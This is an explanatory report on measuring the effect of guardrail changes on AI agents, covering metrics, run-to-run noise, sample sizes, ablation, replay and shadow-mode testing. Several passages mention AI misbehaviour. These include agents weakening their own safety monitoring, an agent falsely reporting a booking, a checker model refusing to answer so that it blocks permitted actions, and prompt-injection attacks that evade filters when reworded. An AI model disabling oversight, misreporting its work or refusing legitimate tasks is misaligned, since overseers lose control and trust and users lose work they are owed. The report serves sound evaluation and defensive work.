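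The same study has firmer evidence that the model version matters. When called directly, without agent software, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 declined 12.6% of the time and GPT-5.5 declined 40.5%. The difference was 3.3 percentage points on the computer-building forum but 50.3 on r/Showerthoughts. A team that checked a model update on one kind of traffic could therefore miss a large change on another.

### Changes that nobody records

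Pinning the snapshot doesn't hold constant the settings that the team has left blank. GPT-5.2 uses no reasoning by default, while GPT-5.5 uses medium effort. A team that moves from one to the other without setting the effort has made two changes but recorded only one. Vendors also run their own safeguards. OpenAI says it continuously develops its classifiers, which can block or delay GPT-5.6's output, sometimes during legitimate work. A customer may therefore see completion fall without having changed anything.

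The agent may also read instructions from files outside the version history. OpenAI warns that GPT-6 Astra can be more sensitive to such files than earlier models were, and strongly recommends auditing them. An old line that the previous model ignored might change the new model's behavior.

A metric can move without any change to the agent if the way it is measured changes. Many teams use an AI model as a judge to score the agent's work, and a new version of the judge may be stricter than the last. The parser, the code that turns a model's output into a result, can also cause errors. When Zhang and colleagues sent too many requests to Claude Code at once, it returned error messages, which their parser counted as decisions not to reply. They fixed the problem and reran the test more slowly. A team should give the judge and the parser version numbers too.

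Another team's experiment can also interfere with an investigation. While Anthropic was looking for the bug that made Claude Code forget its earlier reasoning, two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. One concerned message queuing on internal servers, and the other changed how the product displayed the model's reasoning, which happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic has since built tools that make prompt changes easier to review and audit, and has told its developers to restrict model-specific changes to the intended model. It also wants more of its staff to use exactly the same build as the public.

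Agents can alter settings themselves. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out routine tasks (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). A list of approved releases would not include such a change, so a team needs to regularly compare the settings in force with the recorded ones and keep the agent from editing either.

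### What division costs

If each change needs a week to itself, the refund shop's release takes three weeks instead of one, and a team with ten changes waits ten weeks for the last. Each step needs its own evaluation, record and rollback plan. A longer queue also makes a vendor's update or a change in customer behaviour more likely before the queue is finished.

Dividing a release also exposes customers to combinations of guardrails that nobody planned. For the week when Changes A and B are live but Change C isn't, a customer who wants $150 back has to get past the stricter classifier, confirm their identity and then wait for an employee. And if fraudsters are already using other people's order numbers, the shop shouldn't hold back the identity check for a week just to measure the classifier more cleanly.

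## Choosing metrics and measuring how much they move on their own

How long the refund shop has to wait between one change and the next depends on what it measures, and on how much those measurements move when nothing has changed. A guardrail change needs at least six metrics, because an improvement in one can come at the expense of another:

| Metric | In the refund shop | Why the shop needs it |
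|---|---|---|
| Missed harms | Fraudulent refunds paid, per 1,000 sessions | This is the damage that the guardrails exist to prevent |
| False blocks | Honest requests that the classifier stops | A stricter threshold can turn away good customers |
| Task completion | Sessions that end with the customer's request settled | Customers may give up even if nothing blocks them |
| Escalations to people | Refunds that wait for an employee | A guardrail can look accurate by passing every hard case to staff |
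| Cost | Computing and staff time per completed task | An agent that retries after a block uses more computation |
| Latency | Time from request to decision | An identity check can slow a refund without stopping it |

The shop should measure completion from its order records, not from the agent's messages. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent, which can tell a customer that a flight is booked when the database holds no reservation.

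Each count also needs a denominator. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, in which a second agent approves or rejects any action that would reach outside a restricted environment. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 720 went to this reviewer, which rejected 7. That is about 1% of reviewed actions but 0.07% of all actions, so a dashboard that switched between the two would show a fourteenfold change even if the guardrail behaved exactly as before. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the rejections and stopped to ask the user after the other three, so the number of rejections is a poor measure of how much work was lost.

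Detailed metrics can all miss the same fault. When Zhang and Esposito examined a test version of micro1's interviewing agent, the reviewers' overall impression had fallen from 8.5 to 3.9 out of 10, while their scores for nine specific aspects had barely changed. A general question, such as "Did this session go well?", is easy to add and helps catch faults that the specific metrics miss.

### Why the number of blocks is not the amount of harm

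Blocks are the easiest thing to count, because the software logs every one. But the count depends on how many people attempt fraud and how they go about it, as well as on the guardrails. Suppose 100 of the shop's 20,000 daily sessions are fraud attempts, and the guardrails stop 80 of them. The table compares that with three things that might happen next:

| | Attempts | Blocked | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|
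| Today | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| The classifier improves | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Twice as many fraudsters arrive | 200 | 160 | 40 |
| Fraudsters learn to word requests so that they score lower | 100 | 60 | 40 |

Blocks rise both when the classifier improves and when more fraudsters arrive, but losses halve when the classifier improves and double when more fraudsters arrive. When fraudsters adapt, blocks fall by a quarter, and the shop might wrongly conclude that fraud is going away.

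Social media companies faced this problem years ago. Meta's *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021) reports that, of the hate speech the company removed, its systems found over 97% before any user reported it, up from 23.6%. But this rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing", and Meta prefers to measure prevalence, which is how much violating content people see. YouTube's *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate* describes a similar method, in which reviewers label a sample of videos that can include violations the detection systems missed.

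Prevalence still depends on the definition of a violation. YouTube reports that stricter rules on online gambling content in early 2025 slightly raised its rate, because more videos counted as violations. If the refund shop's fraud team widened its definition of abuse in the week of Change A (the lower classifier threshold), measured fraud could rise for the same reason. The shop should keep the definition fixed during a comparison, or relabel the old sample under the new definition.

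### Estimating both error rates from labelled samples

To estimate both kinds of error, the shop needs a person to review a sample of blocked requests and a sample of allowed ones and decide which were fraudulent.

Suppose the classifier blocks 200 requests a day, of which 80 are fraudulent and 120 honest. Its precision, the share of its blocks that are correct, is 40%. Meta's *Precision* estimates this measure from samples of the content that the company has acted on. The false-block rate is only 0.6%, because it divides the 120 mistakes by all 19,900 honest requests. A vendor could truthfully advertise that rate even though most of the blocks are wrong.

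Missed harms are harder to find. Only 20 of the 19,800 requests allowed each day are fraudulent, so a person who labels 1,000 at random should expect to find one. The shop can find more by sampling risky requests more heavily, then correcting for the uneven sampling. Over 25 days, it might label one in five of the 1,000 allowed requests with the highest risk scores each day, and one in a hundred of the rest. If it finds 80 frauds in the risky group and one in the rest, it multiplies the 80 by five and the one by a hundred, which gives an estimate of 500 frauds, or 20 a day. Labeling the same number of requests (9,700) at random would have found only about ten frauds. The estimate is still imprecise, since a fifth of it comes from a single case.

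*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes a content-safety system that draws weighted samples of this kind every day. An AI model labels the items, and the team checks its labels against a set with trusted answers. Human labels need checking too. Meta, for example, may have two people review an item and a third settle any disagreement.

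Claude Code's permission classifier has published error rates of 0.4% for false blocks and 17% for missed harms, but the second estimate is much less precise. A standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.3% to 0.5% for false blocks and about 9% to 30% for missed harms, which were measured on only 52 cases. Anthropic collected those 52 cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore excludes harmful actions that nobody noticed, and the classifier may do better or worse on those.

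False-block estimates can have a similar weakness. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex's reviewer approved 99.1% of the actions that users had approved. This comparison treats a user's approval as evidence that an action was harmless, but in Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, people also approved most of the dangerous ones.

Error rates can be far higher when a request's limits are unclear. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents tasks such as deleting old files, without always stating whose files they could delete. The agents' permission checkers missed between 54% and 93% of out-of-scope actions and blocked between 10% and 37% of permitted ones. For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the rule the action broke appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent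 had read. When the researchers added the missing rules, the miss rate on the same recorded actions fell to between 8% and 26%, so a miss rate means little unless its publisher also says what information the guardrail had. The benchmark is ambiguous by design, so the high rates don't describe ordinary use.

The same study shows why a team needs to track both misses and false blocks. When a stronger model became Claude Code's checker, misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1 of 24, but the checker was broken. The new model refused to answer every time the software requested a considered judgment, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. False blocks rose from 23 to 134 on a separate set of 224 permitted actions, which a team tracking only misses would not have seen.

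### Running the same configuration against itself

Before the shop can say that a change moved a metric, it has to know how much the metric moves without one. It can measure this directly by running the same configuration more than once and comparing the results. When Yang and colleagues sent the same 24 out-of-scope actions to Claude Code's checker three times, it missed 13, then 10, then 16, so its miss rate ranged from 42% to 67%.

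Galeone, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?*, measured this noise more thoroughly. They took the example agent that comes with a public benchmark of financial research questions, left its settings alone, and ran it seven times on 18 questions. An AI judge checked the answers against 149 criteria:

| Run | Criteria passed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 119 | $34.42 |
| 2 | 116 | $28.58 |
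| 3 | 120 | $32.48 |
| 4 | 123 | $32.28 |
| 5 | 105 | $31.79 |
| 6 | 116 | $32.98 |
| 7 | 109 | $29.42 |

The best run passed 18 more criteria than the worst, a difference of 12 percentage points. From one run to the next, 15 to 28 criteria switched between pass and fail. The judge caused little of this variation, since its three votes on each criterion were almost always unanimous. The total cost varied by up to 17%, and the cost of a single question could fall to a sixth of what it had been in the previous run or rise to more than five times as much.

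The researchers then let an optimisation program adjust the agent. In each round, the program read the agent's logs, made one change and ran the 18 questions once more. When its goal was accuracy, it kept any change that raised the pass rate by at least one point, as long as costs did not rise too far. Its first change, a paragraph added to the system prompt, raised the score from 109 to 116, so the program kept it. But runs 6 and 7 in the table also differ by seven criteria, even though nothing was changed between them.

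The second change brought the score to 130, higher than any of the seven unchanged runs and 14 percentage points above the starting score. The program then tried two further additions, one at a time, which scored 113 and 117. Either the additions did harm or the 130 was partly luck. The starting score of 109 was also low for this agent, and the gain over the average of the seven unchanged runs was only about 10 points.

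Galeone and colleagues had withheld nine other questions from the program. Over three runs of each configuration, the gain on these was 1.5 points (95% confidence interval −5.3 to +7.2). Besides luck, a likely reason is that the program had written its instructions to settle ambiguities in particular development questions, and they were of little use elsewhere.

The same program did much better when its goal was to cut costs. On the unseen questions, the cheaper configuration cost 34% of the original, with an interval from 22% to 58%. No two consecutive identical runs had differed by more than 17%, so this was a real saving. Accuracy fell by 3.7 points, which the researchers class as within noise, but the interval includes a loss of 8.9 points, so accuracy may not have held up.

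The researchers say that an instruction saved 16% when it was in the system prompt but nothing when it was in a tool's description. This claim fails the paper's own test, because the 16% comes from a single run and two identical runs had differed by 17%.

That result came from one agent and a small set of questions, but larger tests are noisy too. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents on a benchmark of 500 programming tasks, repeating every task ten times for each configuration, for a total of 60,000 runs. The best and worst of the ten scores were between 2.2 and 6.0 points apart, depending on the configuration. Setting the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, to zero did not remove the variation. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), their analysis implies that a team needs about 9 runs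 to detect a gain of 2 points and about 36 to detect a gain of 1 point. Detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many runs because noise shrinks with the square root of the number of runs.

Scores vary more between evaluations when the test set is small. In *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), two evaluations of the same model differed by 0.3 to 3.7 points on most benchmarks but by about 11 points on a finance benchmark with 50 tasks.

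A team that can't repeat every run can at least repeat the baseline runs. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) ran every unchanged configuration three times to measure its noise, and ran most of the changed ones once. The baseline's noise is a fair estimate for a changed configuration only if the change doesn't make the agent more erratic, so the paper also repeated nine of the changed configurations to check.

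On live traffic, the equivalent is an A/A test, in which both groups get the same configuration. The shop can also run one on old logs by repeatedly splitting past sessions at random into two groups and comparing them. With 1,000 sessions in each group, the completion rates should differ by more than 3.4 points about one time in twenty by chance alone. If larger gaps appear much more often, something is wrong with the comparison. For example, the same customers may return several times a day, so their sessions are not independent.

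Repeating the baseline shows only the noise from things that vary between the runs. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* found a gap of 6 percentage points on one coding benchmark between the setups with the most and the fewest computing resources. A team that ran its baseline ten times on one setup would not see this difference. If the team then tested a guardrail change on another setup, it could mistake the difference for an effect of the change.

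Noise measurements also go out of date. Zhang and Esposito found that much of the change in the interviewing agent's quality happened between logged releases. They estimate that after about five weeks without new reviews, the firm could no longer tell whether quality had shifted by as much as its largest release effect. The estimate is loose, ranging from 1 to 21 weeks, but it is a good reason to measure the baseline again just before a change.

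### When the reviewer or the judge changes

A score can also move because the reviewers change. Zhang and Esposito analysed 2,611 interviews that micro1's reviewers scored between March and August 2026. One reviewer worked throughout, and a second joined on 21 May and scored about half of each batch from then on. On the same batches, the second reviewer's quality index scores were 0.79 standard deviations lower than the first's.

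This hid a real improvement in the scores. The raw average rose by only 0.002 standard deviations a month. After Zhang and Esposito adjusted for the reviewers, the index rose by 0.10 a month and 0.53 in total. The first reviewer's scores alone showed a similar rise, so the result doesn't depend on the adjustment. The rise could still partly reflect a change in the candidates, since the mix of jobs and the way people found the firm both shifted. But complaints about interviews also fell, by about 10% a month relative to complaints about other technical problems.

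The second, stricter reviewer's scores need a separate adjustment for each question, rather than one constant subtracted from all of them, because his strictness varied by question. He was much harsher than the first reviewer about latency, where someone has to judge how long a pause is too long, but the two agreed about whether the video had frozen. He also flagged fewer critical failures.

Zhang and Esposito apply the same rule to AI judges, writing that "a judge version is a rater". Before the refund shop retires an old judge model, it should have the old and new versions score the same few hundred sessions and compare the scores question by question. With human reviewers, it should have two people review part of every batch and keep at least one reviewer from each batch to the next.

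A scorer can also be wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, audited a widely used benchmark that checks an agent's work by looking at the final state of a database. To produce the right answer for comparison, the benchmark's scoring function reset the database and carried out the correct actions, but it never restored the agent's version. Chen's own software scored each session a second time after it had ended, so it often graded the correct answer instead of the agent's work. Once Chen corrected this, the success rate over 4,320 sessions fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. Each agent lost between 24 and 34 points, and a different agent ranked first. Repeated runs would not have exposed the fault, because it inflated every run. A better check is to score a few sessions that are known to have failed.

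### How many sessions a comparison needs

Once the shop knows its normal rates, it can work out how much traffic a test requires. By convention, the test should have 80% power, which is the chance of detecting the effect if it exists, and a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no effect. For a metric that is a simple rate, the number of sessions needed in each of two equal groups is approximately:

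n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates before and after the change, 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm in either direction, and 0.84 comes from the 80% power. The shop needs about 6,000 sessions in each group to detect a fall in completion from 82% to 80%, and about 23,500 in each group to detect a doubling of fraud from 1 to 2 per 1,000 sessions.

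In a canary the groups are unequal. If 5% of traffic gets the change, the canary has 1,000 sessions a day and the control has 19,000. The control is then so large that it adds little noise, and the canary needs fewer sessions than the equal-group formula gives:

| | Completion falls from 82% to 80% | Fraud rises from 1 to 2 per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions per group, equal groups | 6,000 | 23,500 |
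| Canary sessions, with 5% of traffic | 3,300 | 16,100 |
| Time at 1,000 canary sessions a day | About 3 days | About 16 days |

Fraud takes longer because the shop is comparing so few events. Over 16 days, the canary would produce about 16 fraudulent refunds at the old rate and 32 at the doubled rate. With counts this small, the formula is only approximate. It also assumes that the shop finds every fraud promptly. If the shop labels one session in ten, only those sessions count toward the sample, so it needs 160 days instead of 16. If some frauds surface weeks later, when the real customer complains, the shop has to wait for those as well.

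The mismatch is especially dangerous when a team loosens a guardrail. After three days, the shop might have good evidence that the higher approval limit (Change C) had not cut completion by 2 points, but almost no evidence about fraud. The team might then call the change safe too early.

### Watching several metrics at once

The more metrics a team tests, the more false alarms it should expect. If a team tests each of 20 independent metrics at the 5% level and the change affects none of them, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. With the six metrics at the start of this section, it would be 26%. Metrics on the same agent tend to move together, which usually lowers the chance somewhat.

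A simple remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of metrics, so with 20 metrics, each is tested at 0.25%. When Zhang and Esposito looked for trends in nine aspects of interview quality, five passed the ordinary 5% test. Four passed a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among the positive results, and only one passed a stricter correction that limits the chance of any false alarm.

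A correction also makes real harm harder to detect. Testing fraud at the 0.25% level would nearly double the canary traffic the shop needs, from 16 days to about 31. A false alarm about fraud might delay the shop by a few days, while a missed rise costs money every day. The shop would do better to name one or two deciding metrics before the release, such as fraud and completion, and test those at the 5% level. It can treat a movement in any other metric as a lead to check on fresh data.

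### When harms are too rare to count

Some harms may never occur during a test. If the shop sees no events in n independent sessions, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. At that rate, the chance of n clean sessions in a row would be only about 5%. After one day of canary traffic with no fraud, the rate could still be as high as 3 per 1,000, three times the shop's current level. To rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000, the shop would need 30,000 clean sessions, or a month of canary traffic.

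The last batch in Zhang and Esposito's data had no critical failures in 35 interviews, and the firm's summary showed a rate of 0.0%. By the rule of three, the true rate could have been as high as 9%. Even if the true rate had stayed at the 2.5% they estimated two weeks earlier, a batch of 35 would have had no failures about 40% of the time.

The sessions also have to be independent. Anthropic commissioned a test that tried 72 attacks ten times each against Claude Code with its classifier on, and every attempt failed. Ten tries at one attack give little more evidence about other attacks than one try would. With 72 as the count, the upper limit on the attack success rate is about 4%, compared with 0.4% if all 720 attempts are treated as independent.

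When harms are this rare, a team can learn more from near misses, which are harmful actions that got past one guardrail before another stopped them. In the refund shop, these would be fraudulent claims that the classifier passed and an employee then refused. They happen more often than losses, and each one shows where the classifier failed. But they have the same weakness as block counts. Change C sends fewer refunds to employees, so near misses would fall even if more fraud was getting through.

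Seeded test cases avoid this problem because the team knows how many there are. The shop could have its staff submit invented fraudulent claims and count how many the guardrails stop. Detecting a fall in that share from 80% to 70% takes only about 290 claims per configuration, whereas detecting a doubling of real fraud takes 23,500 ordinary sessions per group. Trębacz and colleagues test Codex's reviewer on synthetic cases because OpenAI's internal traffic contains too few dangerous actions. The result depends heavily on the cases chosen. Their reviewer stopped 99.3% of hidden-instruction attacks in three categories, but 90.2% when they included other categories, such as destructive deletions. They say most of the extra misses were not serious enough to block. Seeded cases also measure only how well a guardrail handles the attacks its testers thought of, not how often real ones occur.

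Grading harms by severity gets more information out of the few that occur. Anthropic had a model grade sessions that its safety systems had flagged, on a scale from 0 for a fully reversible local action to 10 for irreversible harm to a whole company. Deleting rows from a live database rated at least 7. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action at level 7 or above that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users had chosen their own mode, so differences in their work could explain part of the gap. For the refund shop, the natural measure of severity is money. Change C lets refunds of up to $200 through without review, so the average loss could double even if the number of frauds stayed the same.

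## Testing each change before it reaches users

The refund shop can test a change before it affects customers. It can run an ablation, which means removing or adding one component and rerunning a fixed set of test cases. It can replay recorded sessions through the new configuration. It can also run a new guardrail on live traffic in shadow mode, without enforcing its decisions.

### Ablation

An ablation starts with a set of test cases, which for a guardrail should include both harmless and harmful requests. The team runs the current configuration on every case and records each result. It then changes only one component and runs the same cases again. Anthropic found the faulty line in Claude Code's system prompt this way.

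Running the same cases twice lets the team compare results in pairs, which makes the test much more sensitive. Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Guardian Agent Bench*, introduced GuardianAgentBench, a set of 580 scenarios in which agents handle work such as email, calendars and customer service. Just under a third of the scenarios contain a planted problem, such as an error message or incomplete data. An agent passes if both its answer and its sequence of tool calls are correct. The researchers ran Claude Opus 4.5 with and without a guardrail that checks each tool call before it runs:

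| | Passed with the guardrail | Failed with the guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without it | 427 | 2 |
| Failed without it | 30 | 121 |

The pass rate rose from 74.0% to 78.8%. Both runs used the same scenarios, so only the 32 that switched between pass and fail affect the gain, and its 95% confidence interval is 3.0 to 6.7 points. Some scenarios would switch even if nothing had changed, but chance alone should make about as many worse as better. If the two runs had used different scenarios, the interval would have been about 0 to 9.7 points, and the gain might have been luck.

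Naik and colleagues also compared the guardrail with a cheaper option, adding safety instructions to the system prompt. Across six models released in 2025, the guardrail raised scores by 2.8 to 7.7 points and beat the instructions on every model. The instructions added 5.5 points for DeepSeek-V3.2, one of the weaker models, but made almost no difference to Claude Opus 4.5 (+0.4), Gemini-3-Pro (+0.3) or GPT-5.2 Pro (−0.3).

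The guardrail combined three checks: whether a tool's inputs are valid, whether the agent has skipped a tool it needs, and whether a call is redundant. The researchers switched on all three together, so the results can't show which one caused the gain. They also used one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to write the scenarios, run the checks and judge the results. The guardrail may therefore have done well partly because the checks and the judging applied the same standard for a correct answer.

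### An edit that helps one task and hurts another

An ablation measures only what its test cases cover. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, tested several general-purpose additions to a prompt on two small models, with 30 cases for each of three kinds of task. One addition was a group of generic rules at the end of the user's prompt. It had these effects on the number of cases passed:

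| Task | Qwen 2.5 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting data in a strict format | 4 → 22 | 0 → 2 |
| Answering from supplied sources, with citations | 26 → 9 | 19 → 22 |
| Following instructions about form | 20 → 17 | 20 → 20 |

A team using Qwen that tested only data extraction would have shipped the rules and broken its citations, while a team using Llama would have seen little change in anything. Commey ran each case once, so a shift of two or three cases could easily be chance, but Qwen's two large shifts are well beyond that. The citation test was also crude, since it looked for citation marks and certain expected words without checking whether the source supported the answer. And because Commey added the rules as a group, we can't tell which of them caused the damage.

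### Adding one guardrail or removing one

A team can measure a guardrail's contribution by adding it to an agent with no guardrails or by removing it from an agent with all of them. The two methods give different results if two guardrails catch the same cases.

Suppose the refund shop submits 100 invented fraudulent claims to a test copy of its agent, with human approval switched off. The classifier alone stops 60 claims and the identity check alone stops 50. They overlap on 40 claims, so together they stop 70.

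| | Classifier | Identity check |
|---|---|---|
| Extra claims stopped when the shop adds it to an agent with neither | 60 | 50 |
| Extra claims let through when the shop removes it from an agent with both | 20 | 10 |

The two guardrails together stop 70 claims, but the first row adds up to 110 and the second to only 30. Both rows are correct. To decide whether to install a guardrail, the shop should test adding it to the configuration that customers will use, and to decide whether to retire one, it should test removing it from that configuration. But the shop can't use the second row to justify retiring both guardrails, because that would let all 70 claims through.

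Maiorano (2026), in *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, gives a real case of overlap. Maiorano ran an automated scanner against simulated AI services with no defences, with only a filter for suspicious phrases, with only usage limits, and with a full set of defences. In one category of harmful request, the scanner recorded 12 findings against the undefended service and none when either the filter or the limits were used alone. Each defence therefore appears to prevent all 12 findings. If the shop's logic holds here, removing either one from the full set would have made no difference.

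That overlap depended on the scanner's speed, because it sent requests so quickly that the usage limits cut it off. In a second test, Maiorano sent 60 requests slowly enough to stay under the limits, and the filter blocked six. When another model reworded the requests, the filter blocked only 5 of 300. A guardrail can thus appear effective in an ablation but protect only under the conditions of that test. Maiorano also notes that testing defences one at a time cannot measure how they interact, which would take a factorial test of every combination.

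Removing a layer can also give a misleading picture of its contribution when an earlier layer decides what reaches it. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (2026) found that for 16 of 19 layered defences, the layers' contributions had been measured by removing or isolating components. It recommends also replacing the layer with one that always gives the same answer. For example, suppose a first filter passes 100 suspicious requests to a second classifier, and 95 of them are harmful. Removing the classifier could let all 95 through, which makes it look indispensable. But a rule that blocked every request would stop the same 95, so the classifier's only advantage over that rule is that it can let the five harmless requests through.

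A new guardrail can also break an old one. *The Price of Safety* (2026) measured four defences for an agent's memory, keeping the model, questions, judge and other settings the same. When the researchers stacked all four, one defence could no longer reach the memory and failed on every question. They noticed because the software crashed, and they warn that a silent failure might have looked like a valid result. A team should therefore check the logs to confirm that every guardrail ran.

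### Effects too small to credit to a defence

Even a careful ablation can accidentally vary something else. Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, examined a public benchmark of 400 attacks on agents. The benchmark's software listed the agent's tools in an order that depended on a seed, a number drawn at random when the program started. Reruns with the same seed gave identical results, but a different seed changed up to 17% of an agent's results. The overall share of successful attacks moved by no more than 5 percentage points because most of the changes cancelled out.

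The researchers therefore set a strict test for three defences that work by changing the prompt. They ran each agent with and without the defence, at two seeds. They added the share of undefended results that changed with the seed to the share of defended results that changed, and called the sum the margin. They credited an effect to the defence only if it exceeded the margin at both seeds. Of 18 combinations of defence and agent, five passed:

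| Defence | Agent | Change in successful attacks, in points, at each seed | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning around the task | Mistral-Nemo-12B | −26.2, −25.1 | 6.2 |
| Warning around the task | Llama-3.1-8B | −23.0, −21.2 | 20.2 |
| Warning around the task | Qwen3.5-9B | −10.0, −8.5 | 5.0 |
| Markers around the task | Qwen3.5-9B | −8.2, −8.5 | 5.2 |
| Markers around the task | Qwen3-8B | +18.0, +20.5 | 8.0 |

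The markers made attacks succeed less often on one agent and more often on another, so a team can't assume that a defence tested on one model will have the same effect on a different one.

The other 13 effects may still be real. The margin assumes the worst case, in which every result that depends on the seed goes against the defence, so it is much stricter than an ordinary test for chance. The third defence, which repeats the task after every tool result, never exceeded the margin. On Llama-3.1-8B it lowered successful attacks by 4.5 points with one seed and 1.8 with the other, against a margin of 25.8. Bounite and Iklassov then tested eight new tool orders, each with and without the defence. The defence lowered successful attacks under all eight, by 4.8 points on average, which is unlikely to be chance.

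The benchmark's original paper reported 39 effects of the same three defences, each as a single value with no measure of noise. Of these, 32 were 5 points or smaller, and changing the seed alone could move the total by that much. The original paper tested different models, so this doesn't prove those effects were noise, but a single run of each configuration could not have ruled that out.

Large effects need checking too, because much of the apparent gain in safety came from agents that had stopped working. On Mistral-Nemo-12B, 69% of the attacks that the warning stopped ended without the agent calling any tool, and the share of cases in which the agent called a tool fell from 94.6% to 40.8%. On Llama-3.1-8B, the same warning cut success at the ordinary tasks from 50.5% to 17.0%. With the markers, Qwen3.5-9B called a tool in 44.2% of cases instead of 80.8%, and when it did, attacks succeeded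 about as often as before.

### Replay

Replay draws its test cases from real sessions, so they resemble what customers ask. Replay is simplest when a change doesn't alter what the agent does before the decision being tested. For example, the refund shop can test the lower classifier threshold (Change A) without running the agent, by pulling up every past request that scored from 0.6 up to 0.8 and having its staff label a sample.

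A change to the model or its instructions requires more work. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI replays conversations before it releases a model:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Grade the replies for each kind of unwanted behaviour, and use the rates as a forecast.
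4. After the release, grade real replies in the same way and compare.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports an analysis of about 1.3 million conversations in which a typical forecast of a behaviour's rate was off by a factor of 1.5. The replay method correctly predicted a rise or fall in 12 of the 13 comparisons where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, while OpenAI's existing set of difficult prompts did so in 7. For GPT-5.4, however, replay was no more accurate overall than assuming that nothing would change. It was closer on 11 of 20 behaviours, but its average error was no lower. Its worst forecast was 1.7 incidents per 100,000 replies, when the real figure was 35.2.

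To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. They concluded that the largest errors came mainly from differences between the replay software and the live system, and less from changes in what users asked. The refund shop can run the same check by replaying its current configuration before the new one. If the replayed rates differ from the recorded rates by more than run-to-run noise, the replay isn't ready to test a change.

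An agent's later steps depend on its earlier ones, so a recorded conversation stops applying once the new configuration does something different. Suppose a recorded customer asked for a $60 refund, and the agent looked up the order and issued it. In a replay with the identity check (Change B), the agent looks up the order and then asks the customer to confirm who they are. The recording has no reply to that question, so the shop can tell that the agent follows the new instruction, but not whether the customer would have answered or given up.

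Tool calls raise the same problem, and replaying them on the live system could issue real refunds. *DNative-Twin* (2026) lists three substitutes: the recorded result, a read-only copy of the tool, or a stand-in that returns a preset result or failure. The recorded result is the easiest to use, but it fits only while the agent makes the same request as in the recording. *ControlScope* (2026) instead rebuilds a session up to a chosen point in an isolated workspace and lets the agent continue from there, so later results reflect its new actions. The rebuilt workspace can be wrong because recordings usually contain what the tools returned but not the full state of the underlying files. *Trace2Eval* (2026) checks a rebuilt workspace by repeating the original tool calls and comparing the results with the recorded ones.

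OpenAI had another model imitate the tools in 120,000 sessions of its internal coding agent. At first, a model asked to tell real sessions from simulated ones mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. After the imitator gained access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool results and read-only connections, the rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable. Williams and colleagues found the original session less useful when the new model took a very different path. Realism is also limited as evidence because a simulated customer who confirms their identity and one who leaves can look equally realistic, while the shop needs to know how many real customers would do each.

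The shop must also decide what counts as a different outcome. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) separates several levels of comparison, including the final decision, the tools used, their order and their inputs. Two sessions could use the same tools in the same order and still send the refund to different accounts, so the shop should compare the inputs too.

### Shadow mode

To run Change A in shadow mode, the shop applies both thresholds to every live request. The old threshold determines the outcome, and the software logs what the new one would have done. Some products have a setting for this, such as the "observe" mode described in *Tuning*, Cisco's guide to its DefenseClaw guardrails. The team adjusts the rules using the recorded alerts, then switches to "action" mode, which enforces them.

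Shadow mode is a good way to measure false blocks because it uses real traffic and mistakes don't affect customers. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a monitor that looks for signs of fabricated text in an agent's output. On its first day in shadow mode, the monitor wrongly flagged a star-rating field that legitimately repeated across about ten sources, and it would have made the same error every day. The developers fixed the problem that day, and the monitor then flagged nothing for 26 days. Those 26 days are good evidence about false alarms but little evidence of whether the monitor would catch real fabrication.

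The log also saves labelling work, because staff need to review only the cases where the old and new guardrails disagree. *Owner-Harm* (2026) reports on a guardrail that ran in shadow mode beside an older rule-based system for 11 days. The two disagreed on 161 of 30,204 tool calls. After reviewing a sample, the developer considered the new guardrail right to flag 157 of these and wrong to flag four. The developer knew the guardrail's decisions during the review, which may have biased the assessment in its favour. The 99.47% agreement between the systems doesn't measure accuracy, since both may have missed the same harmful calls. To find those, staff would have to label a sample of the calls that both systems allowed.

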